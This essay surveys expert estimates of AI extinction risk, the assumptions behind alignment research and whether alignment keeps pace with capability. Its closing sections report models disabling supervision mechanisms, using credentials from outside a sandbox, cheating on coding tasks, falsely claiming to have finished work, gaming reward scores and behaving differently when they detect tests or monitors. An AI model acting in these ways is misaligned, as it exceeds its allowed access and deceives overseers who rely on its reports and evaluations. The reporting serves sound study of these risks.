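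This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 survey. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity and is already filling the internet with false information could reasonably name the false information as their main worry. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought this way. Most gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, but when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various dangers deserved, false information came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

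The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12 percent, slightly more than the share for malicious use. That total is a maximum, since some answers fell into several categories and many worries about control have nothing to do with extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". She did most of the sorting by hand and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

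The UCL survey shows that existential risk wasn't the main concern of most AI researchers in 2024, contrary to the impression given by headlines, but it doesn't show how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The two surveys found roughly similar views on the overall balance of good and bad. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and in the 2023 survey, 68 percent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

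Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, when 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain. Researchers might also want slower progress because they are concerned about jobs or fraud, without expecting a catastrophe.

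### Whether knowing the arguments changes minds

For the 2025 study *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many had never come across basic ideas from AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who worried least also knew the fewest of these ideas. Broadly, some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that might escape control. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

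One explanation is that the arguments are convincing, so people who learn them start to worry. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to seek out the arguments. In that case, teaching the arguments to other people might not make them worry. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Expecting advanced AI could also lead researchers both to worry about it and to read about it. People have little reason to study how to control a machine they think nobody can build. In the UCL survey, 51 percent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5 percent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, since about 95 percent of the researchers who expected AGI named something else.

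The organizers of the 2022 tournament later tested more directly whether discussion reduces disagreement. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work through each other's arguments. Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the most informative to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

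This counts against the idea that sceptics doubt the risk only because nobody has explained the arguments to them. But the study had only 22 participants, who had already formed firm opinions, so the arguments might still persuade other people. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong, since the two sides were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

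Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in expected dates therefore account for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates (0.25 squared is about 0.06). People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether developers will be able to control it, whether governments will act in time and whether a powerful AI would have any reason to harm people.

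In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes how he came to study the question, though he wasn't especially worried. He had always been more anxious about climate change, but knew that he had thought about it far more than about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who predicted superhuman mathematics, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and invited him to join a new institute's advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided to work through the arguments. He therefore encountered a respected colleague's alarm before he knew the arguments well. If this is common, some experts may be worried partly because they trust their colleagues, and the number of worried experts would overstate how many had judged the matter independently.

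### The statement by AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They see "a real risk" that automated AI research will make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They also say that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

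The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would require, so that people have the option if they need it. It doesn't call for a slowdown or give a probability of catastrophe.

Individual signatories gave varied reasons in their comments. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger argued that if AI is going to be as transformative as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Someone could accept her argument and still think extinction very unlikely.

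The statement is strong evidence that many people inside these companies, including some of the most senior, take a loss of control seriously. It is weaker evidence about what the typical employee believes, because thousands of other employees didn't sign, and they may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy.

### The warnings of September to November

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of model training, and he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He insisted that this was not a marketing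 stunt. Coxon was describing what other people think could happen, and he gave a date but no probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", or by about 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the forecast as one about 2030, which is nearer to Coxon's date. A reader could easily conclude that Hubinger saw a one in ten chance of extinction within four years, which he hadn't said.

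Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, though he gave no odds of a particular outcome.

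Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, does not tie his estimate to a particular year.

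Christiano's warning is about takeover, while Hubinger, Nanda and Irving estimated the chance of extinction, which can be much lower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if AI took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. On that view, a 40 percent chance of takeover would mean a 10 percent chance of extinction from it. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of four if one is estimating takeover and the other extinction.

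### Prominent researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has dismissed these fears for years. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", and argued that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human nature onto them. Dietterich, Narayanan and Kapoor, also well-known computer scientists, think the attention to extinction is misplaced, and Klainerman is a mathematician of similar standing to those who have raised the alarm. Because both sides include eminent people, their reputations can't settle the question.

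Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. LeCun doubts both that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence and that an intelligent machine would want to dominate people. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened his doubt about what these models can do, but they don't show that an intelligent machine would want power. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that capability will quickly lead to power.

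Public warnings also give a lopsided picture of expert opinion. A researcher who becomes alarmed has a reason to resign, sign a statement or talk to a journalist, while one who isn't alarmed usually says nothing publicly. But employees may also keep quiet about their fears to protect their careers. Coxon wrote that senior people moderate their language in the press, and he expected this to make the figures they give publicly too low. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking people who wouldn't otherwise speak up, but they still miss those who choose not to reply.

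### How much the numbers can tell us

Shendruk mainly objects that estimates of this kind, which people in the industry call p(doom), sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is largely right. Forecasters have no record of civilizations that built superintelligence, so they can't estimate the risk the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from millions of houses. They also normally learn by finding out that they were wrong, but nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

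But the criticism applies equally to low estimates, since 0.1 percent has no more data behind it than 50 percent. People who refuse to give a number still have to decide whether to support a law or take a job. An estimate is useful mainly as a summary of someone's judgement, which others can question step by step.

Even the sceptical estimates are large enough by ordinary standards to matter for policy. Gowers calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the lowest in the table, amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. MIT Sloan reports that a study of 272 experts found catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels safety standards usually allow. A government that accepted the superforecasters' estimate would have good reason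 to spend money on reducing the risk, but much less reason to halt AI development and give up the benefits than one that accepted Irving's.

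## Why alignment research starts from the premise

An alignment researcher can start work without settling any of these disagreements. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can spend years on the same method for supervising a very capable AI, and their papers may not mention either number. Much of the field assumes that such AI may come. Three leading companies have written down their assumptions, which differ quite a lot.

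### What the companies assume

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research and defend each of them. The assumptions shape what the researchers work on:

| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the present way, with more compute, more data and better algorithms | Safety methods should fit into present training |
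| AI capability won't stop at the level of the best humans | People can't supervise such AI alone, so AI has to help |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Safeguards should be ready to use at any time |
| AI research done by AI may speed up progress | AI may have to do much of the safety research too |
| Capability won't make huge sudden jumps if compute and research effort grow steadily | Researchers can test their methods on each new model and fix what fails |

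Some of the defences are stronger than others. Shah and colleagues support the second assumption by saying that they looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none, which they admit is somewhat anecdotal evidence. They also describe two developments that would prove them wrong. If the present way of building AI stops producing progress, much of their research will become less relevant, but the danger will also shrink. If developers switch to a completely different kind of AI, many of the plans will no longer apply and DeepMind will have to rethink its approach.

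All five assumptions concern how AI will develop. They cover only the first two steps of the chain, not whether capability will turn into enough power to end humanity. Shah and colleagues write only that AGI could cause "severe harm", meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity. They count existential risks as clear examples but set no lower limit. They plan for systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new dangers of superintelligence to later research. DeepMind's plan therefore rests on a weaker claim than the capability premise.

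OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, using 20 percent of the compute the company had secured. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human disempowerment or extinction, but gave no argument for either claim. According to a footnote, the team focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because OpenAI was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and chose to aim at the harder target. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had left.

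Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the most open about doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that almost everyone who had called their own work one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, and that its employees might be biased because they build AI. It still thought rapid progress towards AI that could do most intellectual work was more likely than not, and too plausible to dismiss even if its employees were biased.

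### Research that holds without the premise

Alignment research can start without this premise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it finish sooner. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use harsh factory cleaners on an office carpet. It has to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer its questions about every object on the floor.

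Anyone who bought such a robot would want these problems solved, whatever they thought about extinction. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them can make the discussion vague and speculative. They contrasted their approach with that of a "futurist community" worried about superintelligence. They expected practical experiments to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

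The premise can enter after a problem is first posed, as it did with the wrappers and phones. Amodei and colleagues called that problem scalable oversight: a person could judge each case, but asking them every time would take too much of their time. Researchers now mostly use the term for judging the work of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, where a person might not be able to judge the case at all. A solution to the first version would be useful today, while the second matters mainly if AI becomes much more capable than people. The two versions also involve some of the same people. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah went on to help found Anthropic, and their co-author Paul Christiano has since warned of an AI takeover.

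Researchers can also assume that AI may cause extinction without assuming AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda that starts from how AI could lead to human extinction and covers technical work that would reduce the risk. It argues that AI could become dangerous enough to do this without reaching human level. The first step of the chain would then matter less, because a system could do enormous damage while still being worse than people at much of their work.

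### Believing and assuming

Alignment researchers can treat the capability premise as something to prepare for whether or not they expect it to come true, just as a ship's crew practises with the lifeboats without believing that the ship will sink. OpenAI's footnote is an assumption of this kind. Anthropic said it believed rapid progress was more likely than not, but it also gave a reason to prepare that would still apply if that belief were wrong.

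Suppose a researcher learns something that lowers her estimate of the chance of powerful AI from 60 to 20 percent. She should change what she believes, but she may have no reason to change what she works on, just as a ship's crew doesn't cancel the lifeboat drill because the forecast has improved.

Many researchers also believe the premise. When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, Axios reported. He was stating a belief, not just a convenient research assumption, though "could" means only that the outcome is possible.

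People can also come to believe an assumption without any new evidence. A researcher who spends ten years working out how a superintelligence might deceive its supervisors will picture it in detail, and vivid possibilities tend to feel likely. Readers can make a similar mistake with a paper that assumes an AI system hides its goals. The paper may contain excellent work on how to detect this, but it provides no evidence that such a system will exist.

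### Reasons to plan for powerful AI without expecting it

Alignment researchers often start from this premise partly because their work matters most if it is true. Anthropic distinguishes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already nearly sufficient, so further alignment research makes little difference to whether there is a catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the most useful thing researchers can do is prove this and raise the alarm. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough good research can prevent it. Anthropic directs much of its work at the intermediate scenario because effort is likely to have the most effect there, but doesn't claim that this scenario is the most probable.

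Research also takes time. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would require them. If a safeguard takes four years to develop and the danger becomes obvious only two years before it arrives, researchers who wait for clear evidence will finish two years late. But DeepMind thinks very capable AI could arrive by 2030, so its plan leaves out theoretical research that might take many years to produce anything useful, although DeepMind considers such research worth funding.

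With most technologies, starting safety work late does limited damage, because companies release a product gradually, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. This can work for self-driving cars, since investigators can find the cause of a fatal crash and engineers can correct it. But trial and error can't prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone or can't be reversed, because the first error is already too late to fix. The physicists who feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere had to rule this out by calculation, because a test could have caused the disaster.

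Early precautions can also do harm. Shah and colleagues point out that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. As a compromise, they propose working on dangers that the next few generations of models could plausibly pose, and postponing more speculative ones until there is better evidence. This approach depends heavily on the assumption that AI capability won't jump. If it did, a postponed danger could arrive before anyone had worked on it.

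Engineers in other fields routinely plan for bad cases they don't expect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example of commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, even though nearly every flight would land safely under a much looser standard. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that evidence of safety should be stronger when a failure would be worse and harder to reverse. He doesn't think alignment researchers should adopt the same number, because they have no record of past failures from which to calculate one.

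The comparison supports taking great care with a powerful AI that somebody is building, but it doesn't show how much of the world's money and talent should go into preparing for one. To decide that, people have to consider how likely the bad case is. Engineers leave out some conceivable disasters because they are so unlikely. Nobody designs an airliner to survive a direct hit by a large meteorite, for example.

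### When the probability matters

Suppose that powerful AI arrives with probability p, and that an alignment project has value V if it does and no value otherwise. The project's expected value is then p × V. The table compares, in arbitrary units, two such projects with a project in another field, such as malaria prevention, that is equally useful with or without powerful AI.

| Probability of powerful AI (p) | Alignment project A (worth 10 if it arrives) | Alignment project B (worth 6 if it arrives) | Malaria project (worth 2 in any case) |
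|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Project A is better than project B by the same ratio whatever p is, because p multiplies the value of both and cancels out. A researcher who has already decided to work on alignment can therefore choose between them without an opinion about p. This is the best justification for papers that assume the premise without defending it.

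The comparison with malaria depends on the probability, p. Project A is better only if 10p is greater than 2, which means p must be above 20 percent. A donor who could fund either project, or a student deciding which field to enter, therefore needs an opinion about the premise.

The probability p doesn't always cancel out of comparisons between alignment projects either. A third project, C, of the kind that Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016, might be worth 8 if powerful AI arrives and 2 if it doesn't, because it also makes ordinary AI more reliable. Its expected value would be 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, so project A would beat it only if p is above 50 percent. Researchers who take powerful AI for granted would always choose A, which is a mistake if p is really 30 percent.

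The choice between projects also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose a quick project is worth 4 whenever powerful AI arrives, while a slow one is worth 10 but only if powerful AI takes more than eight years to arrive. Here p cancels, and the slow project is better only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that powerful AI, if it arrives at all, takes more than eight years. DeepMind's preference for safeguards that it could use at any time follows the same logic.

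V measures the difference that a project makes, so it can be as low as 10 even if the survival of humanity is worth vastly more. If survival is worth a million and a project raises the chance of it by one in 100,000, then V is 10. The high value of survival is therefore not enough to justify the work when p is tiny. Estimates of how much one project changes the chance of survival are at least as uncertain as estimates of p, and multiplying them by an enormous stake doesn't make them more reliable.

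### A close community

Researchers who share an assumption have little reason to test it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a small community whose members often know each other, work in the same few buildings and get their money from the same donors. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy and Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Many researchers publish on the community's own forums, where colleagues respond quickly but outsiders seldom review the work.

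*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that recruitment and research reinforce each other in the AI safety community. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, gets career advice from people with the same concerns, and takes a job building language models. By the time she publishes research, she has learned the premise as part of her training, so her agreement adds little independent support for it.

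This community is measurably separate from the field usually called AI ethics, which studies the present harms of AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences. It found that 83 percent of collaborations linked authors within the same field, and that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. But ethics researchers stayed within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did. The study also doesn't measure how many safety researchers accept the capability premise, or how carefully they have examined it.

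*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes what can go wrong in a field whose members badly want, or fear, a particular result. In the 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Then Herbert Terrace reviewed hours of film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" used only the signs for give, orange, me, eat and you, in no real order. He had probably learned that he would eventually get the orange if he kept signing.

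Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs and then gave them a chance to disable the mechanism that supervised them. Some disabled it. They may have been scheming or just following a forceful instruction. Repeating the experiment without the instruction would help show which.

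The community's closeness also helps, because people who already know and trust each other can share results within days, which matters when models change every few months. For years hardly anyone else wanted to do the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Summerfield and colleagues say they are asking for better methods because they take the danger seriously.

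The criticism that the field is too close-knit is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on its members' judgement. There is now plenty of such evidence that AI capability is rising. Outsiders have far less evidence to check on whether capability would turn into power, and whether an AI system would use that power against people, so a mistaken assumption shared across the field could go unnoticed longest on those two questions.

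### Money and company interests

Other critics think the premise persists because it is profitable. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls human extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, September 2026) observes that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably also profit from investment in AI safety. Hubinger's post appeared when Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks, and Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

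AI companies did not invent the fear, since I. J. Good was writing about the danger of ultraintelligent machines fifty years before OpenAI existed. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that these concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to openparliament.ca. The warnings also have a drawback as marketing, because they give governments a reason to restrict the product. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings.

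More plausibly, companies choose which dangers to talk about. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described teams of lawyers and communications staff who searched research papers for anything unflattering. Being selective can benefit a company, because vague warnings about future systems make its technology sound powerful, while a specific problem in a product it sells today puts customers off.

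Company interests matter most when companies use the premise to justify building AI rather than studying its dangers. Anthropic trains some of the most advanced models in the world partly because it thinks researchers can't make enough progress on the most serious problems using weaker ones. It acknowledges that this could make dangerous technology arrive sooner. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster.

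That is a serious omission, and the calculation about projects A and B doesn't help Anthropic here. Training a leading model may do harm as well as good, so the company has to judge whether powerful AI would arrive anyway, how much sooner its own work makes it arrive, and whether its safety research outweighs that. It can't just assume that powerful AI is coming and pick the best alignment project. A company that earns billions from its models is badly placed to judge these questions impartially.

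### Attention to present harms

Lennard mainly argues that talk of extinction lets companies avoid dealing with the harm AI already does, including pollution from data centres and the use of AI in war. Roytburg and Miller call the broader version of this complaint "deferred justice". If preventing extinction always comes first, people denied a loan or a job by a biased system may wait indefinitely for anyone to fix it.

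The evidence is against one version of the argument, that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi showed people stories about existential risk from AI. The stories made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Lennard writes that the chief executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, so her own examples also suggest that the public wasn't distracted from these issues.

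Governments may behave differently, since a parliament can debate only so many laws in a year. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. AlgorithmWatch adds that within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

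This sequence suggests that the warning caused the weaker rules, but doesn't show it. ChatGPT came out between the earlier documents and the speech, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* proposes it as a simpler explanation for the growth of both investment and fear. The paper also concedes that talk of existential risk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms.

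Money and researchers' time are limited, so someone who spends a career on superintelligence can't also spend it on biased hiring software. Whether that is a bad choice depends on the comparison between the alignment project and the malaria project. A critic who puts p at 1 percent and a researcher who puts it at 60 percent will disagree about the choice even if they care equally about the people AI harms today, so calling either concern a distraction doesn't settle the argument.

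They can also reduce the conflict by choosing work that serves both purposes. Roytburg and Miller point out that opaque systems are a problem both for safety researchers who try to understand a model's inner workings and for ethics researchers who want companies to explain automated decisions. But the two fields don't agree on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would cover work on biased loan decisions, but it conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organizations tend to describe their field.

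### Proposals for stricter evidence

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could use. One principle is that somebody independent should verify important claims. In a pilot study, he checked ten alignment papers for good practice. Nine of them discussed their limitations properly, and four reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under deliberate attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

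The sample is tiny, and Navaie scored the papers alone. His measure may also be too strict, because other researchers usually replicate a result after the paper is published, too late for it to cite them. Still, outsiders can audit work before publication, and a field that warns of catastrophe should probably have them do so more often. Navaie has started a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second scorer.

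His code is aimed mostly at people who claim that a method or system is safe, and he wants others to examine each such claim as though it were false. Summerfield and colleagues instead ask researchers who report that a system is dangerous to rely less on striking anecdotes, include control conditions, say in advance what would count as scheming, and avoid describing a model as wanting or intending something without good reason. The two proposals complement each other, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs its safety claims tested, and a reader of an alarming headline about a model that blackmailed an engineer needs the evidence of danger to meet similar standards.

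Such standards are harder to set for the capability premise, because much of it concerns systems that nobody has built or can test. Researchers can at least list their assumptions separately and say which developments would show each one to be wrong, as Shah and colleagues did for DeepMind. Their list would be more useful if it also covered the later steps, for instance by including what they would expect to see by 2030 if capability were not turning into power.

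## Whether alignment keeps up as capability grows

If AI becomes powerful enough to end humanity, people's safety will depend heavily on whether alignment improves as fast as capability does. A method that works on today's models could fail on later ones, because the job gets harder. A model with a bad goal can do far more damage running a company's research than drafting emails. Its work is also harder to check, since hardly anyone can evaluate a new training method just by reading it, as they could an email. A capable model may even realize that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

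*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation group Apollo Research, quotes AI company leaders who acknowledge that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gave the best-known argument that alignment will fall behind. In a 2022 essay, he predicted that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to carry over to a huge range of tasks that nobody had trained it for, but that its alignment would not. He called this the sharp left turn.

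One argument that alignment may not keep up with capability is that failure corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about how steel bends will build a bridge that sags, so any system that learns to build bridges ends up with roughly the same physics, whatever its goals. A system with the wrong goal gets no such correction, because its plans work just as well. Training might give it a goal that matches what people want only in familiar situations, and the difference would show once the system could do things its trainers had never considered.

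Soares's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced brains suited to finding food and dealing with other people. Those brains were also good enough for calculus and for flying to the Moon. The goal of leaving descendants did not carry over in the same way, since people invented contraception.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that this argument is wrong about how people became so capable. He argued that human ability shot up once people could pass on much more of the learning that had previously died with them. AI developers have no similar lost learning to recover, because they train the system directly. This is a good objection to a sudden turn, but a weaker one to a slow turn, in which each generation of models drifts a little further from what people intended.

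A sudden change would be more dangerous than a gradual one, and would contradict Google DeepMind's assumption that capability won't make huge jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of the company's assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

### Why better models might be better aligned

A model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it, and more capable models understand much more. If asked to clear someone's Friday, a weak assistant might delete the appointments, while a better one would know to ask the other people to move them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that has to learn to treat sweet wrappers differently from lost phones, a distinction that today's models can mostly make already.

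The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capability, because judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Most people can tell whether a meal is good even if they couldn't cook it. An AI system could likewise learn what people value well before it could do much to bring it about, especially since human writing is full of moral judgements. An informal study by Google DeepMind gives this some support. Most of the safety-related behaviour of its Gemini models seems to come from the early training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, with less coming from reinforcement learning.

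That finding also gives some support to Soares. Much of the recent growth in capability comes from reinforcement learning. If this training adds a lot of capability and little good behaviour, capability could outgrow good behaviour as developers do more of it.

Knowing what people want is also different from acting on it, as Carlsmith's example of the chess program that tries to lose shows. The optimistic view therefore also depends on the claim that training gets models to use their understanding as people intend. One way to check this claim is to compare successive models.

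### How successive models behave

Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The share was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests that alignment does not always get worse as capability rises.

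Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although he disputed another of the company's safety decisions about the model.

This is evidence for the optimists' view, but it concerns a failure that Anthropic already knew about and had strong reason to train against after the summer's break-ins. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

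Results on very hard tasks are less encouraging. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues report in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Fewer tasks are too hard for a more capable model, which should help, but people then give it harder ones. Models could therefore keep cheating at about the same rate while the work they cheat on becomes more important.

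### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of episodes (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

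A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic therefore also uses a narrower measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looks for cases where awareness of a test influenced a choice the model made. This happened in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

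Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but mentioned it in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

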